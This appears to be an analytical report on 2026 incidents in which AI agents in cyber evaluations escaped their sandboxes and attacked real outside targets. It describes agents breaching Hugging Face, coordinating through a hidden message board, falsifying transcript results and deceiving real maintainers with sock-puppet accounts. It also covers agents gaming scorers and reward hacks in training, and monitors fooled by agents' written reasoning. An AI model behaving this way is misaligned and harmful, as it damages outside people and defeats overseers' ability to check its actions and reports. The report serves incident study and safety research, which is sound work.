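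Hugging Face locked the agents out on July 13 and asked Modal to remove them from the customer's sandbox. Some agents noticed that their credentials had stopped working. One thought the service was overloaded and decided to wait for it to recover.

Other agents returned to OpenAI's own systems. On July 13 they regained administrator access to the package store, and on July 19 agents took control of a research cluster. OpenAI says these actions did not contribute to the Hugging Face breach, but they finally set off the alarm that led to the agents' discovery.

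### How the two companies found out

Hugging Face published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on July 16. The company had established that an autonomous system of AI agents was behind the intrusion, but it did not know who was running the system or which model it used. It suggested either a commercial model whose safeguards someone had bypassed or an open model without restrictions, and did not guess that the agents were taking a test. The company analyzed more than 17,000 recorded events and reported the attack to law enforcement.

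OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its data was affected. On July 19 a monitoring tool flagged unusual activity involving the package store, and staff began stopping the ExploitGym runs. While investigating, they found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had saved on another service. On July 20 they asked Hugging Face to revoke the credentials and learned that it had already revoked two of them while responding to the attack. This was how OpenAI discovered that its own agents were probably responsible (Willison, 2026).

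In its July 21 statement, OpenAI (2026) attributed the attack to GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable "pre-release" model. A week later, it clarified that the second model was a research prototype it had never planned to release. It also disclosed that agents had used exposed credentials to enter four accounts on four other services during the incident.

These statements left out much of what outsiders wanted to know. Fortune (2026) reported on July 24 that AI executives were demanding more details, and OpenAI promised a technical report once it had finished its review. At the end of July, Hugging Face published a technical timeline, which Fortune (2026) described as a 23-page report.

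According to OpenAI's August report, staff had seen warning signs well before the attack. In late May, an internal team noticed an agent using a message board and getting forbidden internet access. On June 27, responders traced an alert to an ExploitGym run that was using the package store both as a message board and as a way into other parts of the network. On-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. The leaders who handled the outage in July did not realize how significant the messages between agents were.

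People at OpenAI had seen agents communicate and escape their network limits before the July runs began. Neither account shows that anyone expected the agents to break into another company, although during training in May, agents had used exposed Hugging Face credentials and created a repository on the site. OpenAI doesn't say whether anyone noticed this at the time.

### Whether the benchmark contributed

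OpenAI asked the outside investigators to consider whether the nature of ExploitGym had contributed to the agents' behavior, and METR concluded that it had. Impossible tasks led agents to look for ways to cheat. The tasks also involve existing software, so agents often thought of downloading other versions of a program or searching online for instructions. Both ideas led them to the package store, where they found the message board. The published description of the second check then gave them a reason to tamper with their transcripts.

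The scale and length of OpenAI's benchmark run also mattered. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents together and let some work for days, so an agent that discovered something could pass it on to others that had time to use it. METR thinks the agents reached some milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have reached alone, even over a long run.

This explanation fits the transcripts well, but an impossible task was not enough by itself. If OpenAI spread its runs fairly evenly across the tasks, thousands of agents must have had tasks they could not solve using their named flaw. Only about 1,200 agents used the main board. The investigators had no comparison group of agents with solvable tasks, so they could not measure how much the impossible tasks contributed.

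OpenAI attributes the incident to a "rare and unexpected confluence of events": impossible tasks, models that persisted for a long time, and messages that drew other agents away from their assigned goals. It also acknowledges that the evaluation lacked safeguards used elsewhere, including monitors that read agents' written reasoning. OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before agents broke into Hugging Face.

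It is reasonable to call the outcome "rare", since by July 28 OpenAI had found no other activity by its models that matched the Hugging Face breach in severity or scale. The word fits the causes less well. The benchmark's designers had already warned that some flaws might be unexploitable, OpenAI had deliberately trained the internal model to persist and collaborate, and agents had been creating message boards since May. Agents running the same benchmark had also taken control of the package store in June. Because these conditions already existed, it was not much of a coincidence that they came together in July.

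### The terms of the outside investigation

Much of this evidence comes from an investigation that OpenAI invited and partly controlled. Two investigators from METR and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models worth about $400,000. The investigators could not run the internal model themselves because OpenAI had shut it down.

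They and OpenAI agreed on seven questions about events from June 26 to July 13. The agreement excluded how the behavior had arisen in training, whether the incident belonged to a wider pattern, how well OpenAI had responded, and the later attack on OpenAI's own systems. Readers have to rely largely on OpenAI's account of these subjects.

OpenAI could remove any nonpublic information. For commercial reasons, it limited the investigators to 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, down from more than 100 in their private report. It also removed some figures on agents' budgets and some details of how it had trained the internal model. The investigators said that, except where noted, OpenAI had redacted nothing else important to their conclusions.

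The data the investigators received improved considerably over the three visits. OpenAI first gave them about 80 transcripts, then about 200 more that it had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. The investigators suspected that much was missing, and OpenAI's own check found that the set covered only about 30% of the relevant activity. OpenAI then invited them back and gave them 1,196 transcripts, chosen by a simple search for agents that had used the main board. They already had some of these.

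The final collection of about 1,300 transcripts was nearly complete for that board. The investigators picked 100 messages at random and, for 93 of them, found the exact action that had produced the message. The additional data also changed their findings. They learned only on the third visit that agents had falsified some of the tool results in their transcripts.

Three people could not read all this material in six days, so they relied heavily on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation. These agents made mistakes and tended to take the side of the agent whose transcript they were reading. The investigators checked examples by hand but expected that some errors remained.

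The most obvious objection to these terms is that the company under investigation set the dates, supplied the data, and commented on drafts. The investigators also disclosed that they worried a harsh report might discourage other companies from inviting outsiders in after an incident, and that this worry had affected their judgment when they drafted, edited, and negotiated redactions. They still stood by their main conclusions and argued that OpenAI's openness had set a good precedent. Readers cannot check how much this worry changed the text, but the report includes findings that were awkward for OpenAI, such as the missing second check.

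The investigators did not see OpenAI's technical report before publication, but the two accounts agree closely on the main events. In both, the first commands ran on Hugging Face's servers at about 16:00 on July 11. The accounts are not fully independent, though, because METR took some technical details of the intrusion from timelines that OpenAI and Hugging Face had produced.

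## Other tests in which agents acted against real targets

The Hugging Face attack combined an impossible task, long runs and hundreds of agents exchanging messages, so it is hard to tell how much each factor contributed. Other hacking tests from 2026 can help, because most of their agents worked alone and ran into different problems. Within about two weeks of OpenAI's first statement, Anthropic, AISI and Meta each disclosed that agents being tested had acted against people or companies outside the test.

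### AISI's cyber range

AISI's *Incident Report* covers tests on two cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for practicing attacks. Between July 25 and 28, seven models made 122 attempts, including 43 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and 35 by GPT-5.6 Sol. The agents had to break into three connected environments and retrieve a final flag. According to OpenAI (2026), the prompt named the networks that were in scope and several systems that were not. It contained no rules for using the open internet, which AISI had made available so that agents could download tools.

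In 10 of the 122 runs, agents took 19 actions on the live internet that AISI considers unsanctioned. Mythos 5 took 17, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. AISI then reviewed all 122 runs, which contained more than 212,000 messages according to The Record. Its review therefore covers the runs in which nothing went wrong, which METR's sample mostly left out.

AISI traces most of the activity to one sustained effort by a Mythos 5 agent. Willison (2026) reproduces a diagram of that effort from AISI's technical report. The agent searched the web for words connected with the exercise and found a real open-source project, which it apparently took to be part of the task. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that the agent also mistook two real developers for legitimate targets because of coincidental matches.

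To solve the challenge, the agent tried to get malicious code into the project. When someone warned publicly that the code was harmful, the agent denied it. It then used a second account to pose as an independent reviewer who had found nothing wrong, and planned the timing so that the two accounts would not look coordinated. A maintainer refused the code. A member of the public who was suspicious of the code ran it in an isolated environment, which the agent could briefly access.

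GPT-5.6 Sol's two actions had less effect. In one, it reused a credential that another developer's agent had left in public to try to get into the range. In the other, it put attack material online for the same purpose, but this failed. An agent had also left public messages offering to work with others on the challenge, and later agents found and used what it had left behind. The ten runs are therefore not independent, which affects any rate calculated from them.

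### The factors AISI names

AISI's blog post gives four contributing factors. Its technical report lists five, according to Out-Law's *UK security body confirms ‘unprompted’ cyber attacks by AI agents*, and one of them is the decision to switch off the developers' misuse filters. Between them, the two documents name at least these:

- The agents were persistent and kept looking for a way through.
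- The task was hard, and in some runs a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that no solution existed within the intended scope.
- Internet access was open, and AISI had no monitoring designed to watch the runs as they happened.
- Nobody had told the agents what they must not do on the internet.
- AISI had disabled the misuse filters.

The faulty prompts come closest to testing whether agents behave differently when the intended solution is unavailable. According to a reader's comment under Schneier (2026), *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, agents on the harder range sometimes received the instructions for the other range. AISI sees good reason to think that near-impossible tasks push models toward more transgressive solutions, but says some agents acted this way even when they had the instructions to solve the task as intended. The blog post doesn't report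 how many runs there were of each kind, so it offers no comparison.

These runs rule out the idea that an agent looks outside the exercise only when the exercise has no solution. They are still consistent with the theory that agents search when a better plan is unavailable, because an agent that has been failing at an open route for hours may see it as unpromising. According to the same comment, the prompt included the instruction "Don't give up if your first approach doesn't work," which may also have encouraged the search.

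Schneier, a security expert who read the published prompt, thinks the models found loopholes in the rules rather than breaking them. He is right that no rule covered the internet, but the prompt listed the networks in scope, and a human tester would probably have taken an unlisted software project to be off limits. The Mythos 5 agent may have mistaken the project for part of the range, in which case it wasn't relying on a loophole.

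AISI had not expected agents to use their internet access against real people. It had accepted the risk with earlier models and admits that it did not revisit the decision quickly enough as capabilities advanced. Willison found the result "entirely unsurprising", given that the agents had open internet access and no filters. That is easier to say after several similar disclosures, but OpenAI had announced the Hugging Face attack four days before AISI's tests began. AISI therefore had some warning that agents might attack outside targets, though not that they would try to deceive people.

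### What AISI says about deception

AISI stresses that nobody instructed the agent to deceive anyone, and describes the deception as a by-product of pursuing the task. Out-Law quotes the institute as saying that it had never seen deception of this severity against a real person, unprompted, in the real world. But AISI is unsure how far the agent recognized that the people were real. Hacking exercises sometimes include simulated employees whom contestants are allowed to fool. If the agent thought the maintainers were simulated too, it made a different kind of error than if it knew they were real.

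According to The Record, AISI said that neither OpenAI's nor Anthropic's incidents had involved deceiving humans. One of OpenAI's agents did propose a disguised code change at Hugging Face, which weakens the contrast with the Mythos 5 agent a little. The difference in scale is still large, because the Mythos 5 agent's main strategy was deceiving people, and it did so for many hours.

### Anthropic's four incidents

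OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to search its own hacking tests. On July 30, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported three incidents among 141,006 runs. In August, the company found a fourth in transcripts the first search had missed. It then searched about 481 million transcripts from many kinds of work and found nothing else as severe.

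The four incidents took place in seven runs, all in environments that the evaluation company Irregular had built. According to the prompts for these capture-the-flag exercises, the agents had no internet access, which implied that any website they reached was not real. However, a misconfiguration had left internet access open. The prompts also set no limits on where an agent could look for the flag.

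The earliest incident, in January 2026, involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. According to Anthropic's September assessment, the agent accidentally made its target unreachable, which left the task impossible. It understood this and tried to end the run, but the command failed because of an error in Anthropic's harness. It tried to give up seven more times. Meanwhile, it looked for other ways to reach the target and came across an outside machine, which it took to be part of the exercise. It gained administrator access, changed settings and read one person's private information. The run ended when the agent ran out of budget.

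This agent had ranked stopping as its best option. Because the broken command made stopping impossible, it then chose from plans it had ranked lower. A test that measured only whether agents attack outside machines would not have shown that this agent preferred to stop.

An internal research model, about as capable as Mythos 5, lost its target because the environment automatically shut down the target machine after 24 hours. The agent searched for it and reached the public internet. It spent a long time testing whether this internet was real and wrongly concluded that it was a complete replica. It then mistook neighboring machines for other contestants' targets and broke into one company's systems. Later it recognized the name of a real company, declared that company out of scope and stopped.

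Anthropic replayed parts of this run with changes. In one version, it told the agent that it could end the task without penalty if the environment had failed, as long as it gave a valid reason. The agent gave up in every replay of this version within four turns of finding its target gone. This is the most direct evidence from these incidents that the lack of an acceptable way to stop contributed to an attack. The replay doesn't fully isolate that factor, because the new instruction also told the agent that environments can fail.

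Claude Opus 4.7 had to find the name of a user of a fictional company's chat application, and its intended target stayed online throughout. In the run that Anthropic studied most closely, the agent worked on that target for about 1,800 actions without finding the user's name. It then searched more widely and found a real company with a name almost identical to the fictional one's. It broke in, downloaded user records and deleted an account. Agents in three other runs of the same task attacked the same company. All four agents eventually recognized that the company was real, but none stopped for that reason.

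The agents were mistaken about whether they had permission. When Anthropic paused the transcript and asked whether the company was real, the model answered yes 89% of the time. Asked whether it had authorization, it answered yes 75% of the time, but it always withdrew the claim when asked who had granted it. In replays, evidence that the company was a long-established business made almost no difference to the agent's actions. A notice on the company's system forbidding access reduced the share of replays in which the agent acted against the site from about 69% to 23%, and nearly all of the remaining activity was reading. An explicit note from the operator reduced the share to zero.

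The Mythos 5 incident is harder to classify. A document in the test environment suggested that the simulated target would install a certain piece of software. The agent decided to publish malicious software on a public registry, expecting the target to install it. Anthropic isn't sure whether the task's designers intended this solution but finds it plausible. If they did, the agent was following the intended strategy, but on the real internet instead of inside the simulation.

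The agent took more than a thousand actions to publish the software. At one point it looked for money to pay for something it needed to register. The registry removed the software within an hour, but fifteen outside systems had already installed it. One belonged to a security company, and the agent used credentials from that system to enter the company's database.

Mythos 5 had plenty of evidence that it was acting on real systems. Early in the run it wrote that publishing on the real registry would be "NOT okay", then decided that it was in a simulation. Anthropic later showed the tool results one at a time to separate copies of the model, which judged 79% of them to come from real systems. During the run, the agent clearly identified evidence as real in only about 1% of its actions. In replays, stronger hints that the systems were real did not significantly change what it did. Telling it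 outright that it was dealing with a live machine on the public internet stopped it from publishing there, but in 22% of those replays it looked for a simulated place to publish.

### How Anthropic changed its explanation

In July, Anthropic described the incidents as "closer to a harness and operational failure" than an alignment failure. It argued that the models had believed the statements in their prompts. It was somewhat encouraged that the newest of the three, an internal research model, had stopped by itself.

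The September assessment withdrew much of this. Anthropic now attributes the attacks to recklessness and to biased reasoning, meaning that the models interpreted the evidence in whatever way let them continue. It regrets having used what the models wrote to make strong claims about what they believed. The encouraging example was also weaker than it looked. When Anthropic replayed the internal model's run from the point where it had stopped, the model stopped again within ten actions only 5.5% of the time.

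The two explanations are partly compatible, since the misconfiguration made the attacks possible and the models then continued despite good reasons to stop. Anthropic's second account deserves more weight because it rests on replays as well as the models' own words. METR has agreed to investigate the incidents independently.

Anthropic also built simulated hacking tasks that could be solved only by going outside the stated scope. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1, both newer models. An automated auditor was trying to provoke such behavior, so the rates are probably higher than a fixed test would produce. Because no task had a permitted solution, the results show how models differ in that situation, but not how much the lack of a permitted solution contributes to the harmful actions.

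### OpenAI, Meta and Moonshot

Irregular's tests also affected two other developers. OpenAI reported on August 4 that one of its models had attacked a real website during a capture-the-flag task. The prompt had told the model that it had no internet access, and the fictional target happened to share its name with a real domain. The model found credentials for the site and used them. The incident closely resembles the one involving Opus 4.7, but OpenAI did not report whether the model had first failed against its assigned target.

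Meta confirmed the next day that one of its models had hacked another company. *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing* (Mann) identified the model as Muse Spark 1.1 and cited an unnamed source who said the model had changed the hacked company's internal systems. A letter from the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026), relying on press reports, describes the task as another capture-the-flag exercise. eSecurity Planet's *Meta AI Agent Exploited Third-Party Flaw During Cybersecurity Test* noted that Meta had not named the company or the systems involved. It is impossible to say why the attack happened without knowing whether the intended route was blocked or how the agent understood its target.

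ITPro's *AI testing firm Irregular the source of ‘misconfigurations’* reports that Irregular told the BBC Meta's case involved the "exact same evaluation-environment issue" as the earlier ones. Six disclosed incidents therefore trace back to one company's environments, so they provide little evidence of how often tests go wrong elsewhere, but more about the models. In Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing organization Apollo Research, said that similar behavior across several developers suggests a stubborn problem rather than a quirk of one company's training. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell put more weight on the people who set up the tests, saying, "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks."

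Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, went online during a test but attacked nobody. The account comes from Frontier Security, which ran the test. Frontier had given the agent a defensive security task and left an internet connection open by mistake. The Next Web (2026) reports that the agent noticed the connection, downloaded the benchmark's answer key and read the solution. It therefore had no need to break into anything. Moonshot did not immediately respond to questions from Reuters, according to The Standard's *Chinese startup Moonshot's AI model breaks out of testing environment*.

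Frontier called this a sandbox leak. AISI, which makes the testing software Frontier used, called Frontier's claims "inaccurate and irresponsible" and said users are responsible for configuring the software, according to eSecurity Planet's *Kimi K3 Reached GitHub During Cybersecurity Test, Exposing Sandbox Gap*.

### Three causes

An agent may act against a real target because it can no longer follow the intended route, because it has mistaken an outsider for part of the exercise, or because its evaluators set up the test wrongly. Most of the cases involve more than one of these causes.

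| Case | Closed route | Mistaken target | Test set up wrongly |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI's range | Agent thought so in some runs, but not all | Yes, in the most serious run | Faulty prompts in some runs; internet access was deliberate |
| Early Opus 4.6 | Yes, the agent broke its target | Yes | Internet left open; stop command failed |
| Internal research model | Yes, the target shut down | Yes | Internet left open |
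| Opus 4.7 | No, but long failure | Yes, similar name | Internet left open |
| Mythos 5, Irregular's test | Unclear | Called the real internet a simulation | Internet left open |
| OpenAI model, Irregular's test | Not disclosed | Yes, same name | Internet left open |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Internet left open |
| Kimi K3 | No sign of it | No attack | Internet left open |

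Ciaran Martin, the founding head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, objects to lumping these incidents together because different failures caused them. He told Scientific American that OpenAI's agents found a way out of containment, while Anthropic and Meta had connected theirs to the internet by accident and AISI had done so on purpose. In his view, all the tests lacked monitoring. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler similarly warns that treating the incidents as one problem will lead to the wrong fixes.

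Martin is right about the fixes, since closing an accidental connection would not have helped AISI, which wanted its agents online. But he sorts the cases by how the agents reached the internet, which doesn't explain why they attacked anyone. Most of AISI's agents had the same access and stayed within the exercise. Two of Anthropic's incidents involved the same kind of misconfiguration, but one agent was trying to quit and the other believed it had permission.

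A monitor's effectiveness also depends on what it is given to read. Anthropic found that one of its existing monitors, which reviews transcripts afterwards, would probably have missed the Mythos 5 incident because it treated the agent's written claims about a simulation as true. It flagged about 1% of the agent's actions, but about half when Anthropic removed the agent's written reasoning. Newer monitors that can block actions as they happen caught the behavior reliably.

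The early Opus 4.6 and internal research model cases are the most useful for deciding whether an objective can push an agent toward attacks. Both agents lost their assigned targets and then turned to outside machines. One tried repeatedly to stop, and the other did stop in replays that offered it an acceptable way to end the task. This suggests that the pressure came from an objective that the agent could neither reach nor abandon. Both agents also mistook their victims for part of the exercise, so neither case shows that having no way to reach its objective is enough to make an agent attack a company it knows is outside the exercise.

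These two cases are less useful for judging whether the strategies were unanticipated. Anthropic said in its July report that its models had used basic techniques, but its staff had not foreseen that the models could reach real systems. AISI's case is stronger evidence of an unanticipated strategy, because AISI had provided the internet access itself and still did not expect an agent to spend hours deceiving a stranger. But some of AISI's agents went outside the exercise even though a working route was available, so its case is weaker evidence that a blocked objective was the cause.

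## What run records show about difficulty, time and training

Two of Anthropic's agents attacked outside machines after losing their targets, but two cases are too few to measure how strongly difficulty pushes agents toward an attack. OpenAI's July tests involved tens of thousands of runs, which is enough to examine whether agents with harder tasks or more time were more likely to take part in the attack.

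### Unsolved tasks

ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 (22%) that no OpenAI model had ever solved. OpenAI found that 93% of the tasks agents discussed on the message board were among those 198. If difficulty had made no difference, the figure would have been close to 22%.

The gap is larger when expressed per task. The unsolved tasks supplied 93% of those discussed from a pool of 198, and the other tasks supplied 7% from a pool of 700:

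(0.93 ÷ 198) ÷ (0.07 ÷ 700) ≈ 47

An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up on the board as one that some model had solved, assuming the 93% counts each task once. In that case, agents discussed at most about 213 tasks (198 ÷ 0.93), and no more than 15 of those were among the 700 solved ones. If OpenAI counted every mention instead, 47 is the ratio of mentions per unsolved task to mentions per solved task, and a few frequently mentioned tasks could account for much of it.

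According to OpenAI's summary of its findings, no model had solved the 198 tasks on the list "prior to the incident". This largely rules out the possibility that the list includes tasks that went unsolved because of the board. An agent that abandons its task to work for the board won't solve that task, so a list made afterwards could have included such cases.

Run length is another problem, and it is harder to remove. When an agent captures its flag by the intended route, it submits the answer and the run ends. An agent with an unsolvable task keeps going, so it has many more hours in which to come across the board. Some of the difference between solved and unsolved tasks may therefore be due to the extra time.

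### Longer runs

OpenAI gave its agents a range of reasoning budgets, some far larger than any in its products, to measure the limits of what the models could do. The agents rarely gave up on a task. OpenAI found that the longer a model could work, the more likely it was to probe its sandbox and eventually take part in the message board. The agents behind most of the incident used exceptionally large amounts of reasoning.

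There are two ways to explain this. An agent may become more willing to break the rules as its permitted options run out, which is what the ranking rule predicts. Or its willingness may stay the same while a longer run gives it more chances. Suppose an agent has a constant 1% chance of breaking the rules in any given hour. The chance that it does so at least once is about 5% over 5 hours and about 39% over 50 hours.

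Telling these explanations apart would require the hourly rate at different points in a run, but OpenAI compared participation with total reasoning effort. It does describe agents turning to more out-of-bounds methods over time, which favors the first explanation. The comparison by effort also has an advantage over the comparison of tasks because OpenAI chose the budgets itself. If it spread them evenly across tasks and models, the comparison is close to an experiment, but OpenAI doesn't say whether it did.

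In *Mean Field Games as a Tool for AI Safety*, Graber (2026) used METR's published timeline of 1,206 agents on the board to compare how long agents had left to run when they first read the board. The median was 26.2 hours for agents that went on to attack Hugging Face and 6.8 hours for the rest. The difference appears regardless of when the agents arrived.

| First read the board (UTC) | Agents | Share that attacked | Median hours left, attackers | Median hours left, others |
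|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 8, 23:00 to July 9, 23:00 | 502 | 44% | 58.8 | 8.7 |
| July 9, 23:00 to July 10, 22:00 | 102 | 62% | 45.3 | 11.0 |
| July 10, 22:00 to July 11, 20:00 | 556 | 65% | 18.6 | 3.1 |
| After July 11, 20:00 | 45 | 87% | 5.3 | 2.3 |

Much of this seems to reflect opportunity. Of the 704 agents still running late on the morning of July 11, when the attack was well under way, 88% attacked at some point, compared with 13% of the 502 whose runs had already ended. Most of those 502 runs ended before there was much of an attack to join. The hours left also differ from the budgets OpenAI assigned, since about a fifth of all runs ended within the same 15 minutes on July 12, probably because something external stopped them.

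### Blocked tasks in training

The internal research model had encountered blocked tasks before July. During training on May 8, an agent had to complete a spreadsheet using linked online documents, but it had no internet access. OpenAI had not meant the task to be impossible. After reasoning for a long time, the agent tried to get online through the package store. It failed but accidentally left a file there.

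Four days later, another agent needed a protein database file that it couldn't reach. It guessed that some other agent might have the file and left a note in the package store asking for it. The next day a third agent needed the same file. Like the first two, it wasn't taking a hacking test. It did have internet access, and when its public searches failed, it used somebody's exposed Hugging Face credential to keep looking.

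OpenAI also found cases where training had rewarded unintended solutions. One agent had to recreate a software library that it could test but not see. It got into the environment that held the original library and copied the library into its answer. Another agent had to publish a post showing a particular time on a site that had no way to set it. The agent explored its surroundings, took administrator control of the machine and changed the time directly.

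Both agents earned a reward. In reinforcement learning, the kind of training OpenAI was using, a reward makes the model more likely to act the same way again. A model that often encounters broken tools and is sometimes rewarded for getting around them can learn to look for a workaround whenever a tool breaks. OpenAI says it tries to fix faulty training tasks, but at the scale of its training it can't ensure that every problem has an intended solution. It adds that a good agent should sometimes find a shortcut, so it is hard to separate acceptable shortcuts from unacceptable ones.

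The rate of out-of-bounds probing rose over part of one training run that contributed to the internal research model. Unauthorized communication between agents stayed fairly constant overall, but the more serious kind, such as sharing data, rose sharply. OpenAI thinks agents began doing this because it had also trained them to work together using an official tool, and they carried the habit over to tasks they were supposed to do alone.

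The model was becoming more capable, and a more capable model notices more ways around an obstacle, so the rate of probing could rise even if the model's inclination to probe did not. OpenAI found these trends by searching old transcripts with monitors it had improved using what it learned from the incident. As a result, the monitors are best at finding behavior that resembles what happened in July.

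Even so, the training record makes it hard to argue that the benchmark alone caused the attack. In *What Happened*, thezvi stresses that the agents built their first message board during training, without the excuse of a cyber evaluation. Willison also came to suspect that training was the key to what went wrong. Before the model reached ExploitGym, it had practiced getting around blocked tasks, and training had rewarded some of that practice.

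This evidence weakens the case against ExploitGym, but it supports the broader idea that agents look for another way to reach an objective when the intended route fails. The spreadsheet agent did this even though its task had nothing to do with hacking. Training also didn't fully determine the behavior, since OpenAI could greatly reduce it by changing the model's harness and instructions.

Agents running the internal research model appear to have attacked more often than those running GPT-5.6 Sol. METR received 1,074 transcripts from the internal model and 122 from GPT-5.6 Sol, all from agents that had used the board. GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for about 5% of the agents involved in the attack. If that share applies to the roughly 700 attackers, about 35 of the 122 Sol agents attacked, or 29%, compared with about 62% for the internal model. The 5% is rounded and the models may have had different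 budgets, so the true gap could be much smaller. We would expect such a gap if training mattered, because both models faced the same benchmark.

A better test would give the same impossible tasks to versions of the internal model from early and late in training. OpenAI has shut the model down, though, so nobody can currently run that test.

### From a fifth of the agents to nine-tenths

Difficulty and time may explain how an agent reached the board, but most agents there joined the attack only after another agent had made progress. METR looked at 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began. Early on July 11, an agent showed that it could read private data from one of Hugging Face's servers. About 20% of the 533 were taking part before then, and the share later rose to over 90%.

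Graber instead measured what share of the agents present at each moment were attacking. It stayed between 20% and 24% for 32 hours, from the afternoon of July 9 to the evening of July 10. No agent had broken into a Hugging Face server yet, so METR's classification must have counted earlier steps as attacks, presumably steps such as looking for credentials. The share passed half at about 09:30 on July 11, reached 85% by 15:30, and leveled off at about 92%.

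Most of the agents had therefore joined before any agent ran commands on Hugging Face's servers, at about 16:00. Not every success led more agents to join, since the share stayed almost unchanged after working credentials were found on July 10. Agents joined after somebody demonstrated a way in, with 8 joining in the first hour, then 38, 74 and 100 in the next three.

The figure of over 90% applies to agents that were around long enough to join. Of the 1,206 agents that ever used the board, 684 (57%) attacked.

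### A mathematical model of joining

Graber tried to explain this pattern with a mean-field game, a model of a large crowd of decision-makers in which each one has little effect alone and responds to the crowd's overall behavior. Physicists use a similar simplification when they replace the pull of many individual particles with an average.

The model starts after the agents have worked out their flags. Each one believes, with probability π, that the scorer will check how it got the flag. If a pass is worth 1, an agent that does nothing more expects to score 1 − π. By attacking, it might find a way to alter the record of its run and so be sure of passing, which would gain it π. It might also get caught and score nothing, which would cost it the 1 − π it already expected. Attacking is worthwhile when

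π × (ψ + εaM) > (1 − π) × η

Here ψ is the rate at which an attacker can fix its own record, and η is the rate at which it expects to get caught. The term εaM stands for the value of helping everyone else on the board, which grows with the number of agents there, M. Rearranging gives the lowest belief at which anyone would attack:

π = η ÷ (η + ψ + εaM)

Suppose an agent cares only about itself, so that the last term is zero, and that η and ψ are both 0.1 per hour. It attacks only if it thinks a check is more likely than not. If another agent then posts a discovery that raises ψ to 0.9, the threshold drops to 10%, and many agents that had held back now have a reason to attack, even though their beliefs about the scorer haven't changed.

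In the model, agents don't attack if they are certain that the scorer doesn't check. They also don't attack if the record is impossible to alter, as long as they see some risk in attacking and aren't certain of a check. Graber prefers making the record impossible to alter, because announcing that nobody will check defeats the purpose of an evaluation. Graber also admits that the second result is nearly true by definition, since altering the record is the only reason to attack in the model. Real agents were also looking for other things, including solutions.

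The model could also explain the 93%. An agent with an impossible task would score nothing on its own, so it gains by reading the board and picking up a flag, whereas an agent with a solvable task could pass honestly and would put that at risk by seeing the flag early. This fits the numbers, but it requires agents to know how reading the board would affect them before they read it, and many came across the board by chance while looking for something else.

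The records support some of the model's assumptions better than others.

| Assumption | What the records show |
|---|---|
| Agents are interchangeable | Reasonable for the roughly 700 that joined, but not for the dozen or so that made the main discoveries |
| Agents respond to the board as a whole | Mostly true, though coordinators also gave particular agents assignments |
| An agent that starts attacking doesn't stop | Nearly true: 28 of 684 stopped while still running |
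| All agents share one belief about the scorer | Nobody measured it, and the versions that fit best drop this assumption |
| Agents see a risk of getting caught | Nobody measured this either |

The basic model predicts roughly the right number of attackers and the right time for the surge. It does not reproduce the long period when about a fifth of agents took part, and it predicts a peak of 309 agents joining in a single hour, when the real peak was 100. Its predictions for the share of agents that had attacked by a given time have a root-mean-square error of 5.4 percentage points, compared with 4.3 for a simple S-shaped curve with no theory behind it.

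Graber then let the agents differ in how likely they think a check is, and added the times of the real discoveries. The best version is off by only 2.0 points. In it, agents that are very sure of a check attack from the start and account for the early fifth. Agents that think a check very unlikely never attack, and each discovery leads some of the agents in between to start attacking.

This version has more adjustable numbers than the S-curve, yet only 21 of the 1,296 settings tried fit better than the S-curve did. It also implies that only about 78% of the agents present late on were attacking, but the real figure was 92%. In the best fit, the typical agent puts the chance of a check at about 8%, which is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's finding that most agents had the right flag and believed it was not enough. But different combinations of belief and perceived risk can produce much the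 same behavior in the model, so the 8% isn't a reliable estimate of what agents believed.

The most useful result is that a sudden rush of joiners is poor evidence that the agents influenced one another. A version of the model in which agents react to the same discoveries, but don't otherwise affect each other's decisions, matches five of the six features that Graber set out to explain. The agents may still have influenced one another, as in a bank run, where each person who joins gives the next one more reason to.

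In the model, the discoveries also can't come from the crowd. When Graber let the attackers' combined efforts produce the improved methods, agents waited for others to do the work, and the methods typically arrived about 20 hours after the surge they were supposed to cause. In the real incident, a dozen or so agents made the breakthroughs, about a hundred reproduced and packaged them, and the rest used the results.

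A low success rate per agent can still mean a high risk for developers who run many agents. Suppose each agent has a one in a thousand chance of finding a way into an outside system. If 1,200 agents try independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 70%. If the agents share a board, the rest can then use the method that worked.

### Rates of cheating in other tests

Tests elsewhere show how often agents break the rules without a message board. AISI used an automated monitor to look for attempted cheating in its cyber evaluations, and The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports the rate for each model:

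| Model | Runs with attempted cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 14.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 11.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9.1% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7.8% |

The GPT-5.4 figure comes from 67 of 475 runs, which gives a margin of error of about three percentage points. If AISI ran the other models a similar number of times, the differences among the three OpenAI models could easily be due to chance, but the gap between the top and bottom of the table probably isn't. AISI treats all the rates as lower bounds because its monitor may have missed some attempts.

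These attempts range from searching for answers online to attacking systems that weren't the target, including the one the agent was running on. Most were much less serious than the break-in at Hugging Face. The most striking case again involved an impossible task, which AISI had created by accident. The agent ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's own evaluation systems, and set off a security alert. AISI thinks the attempt could have worked against less secure systems.

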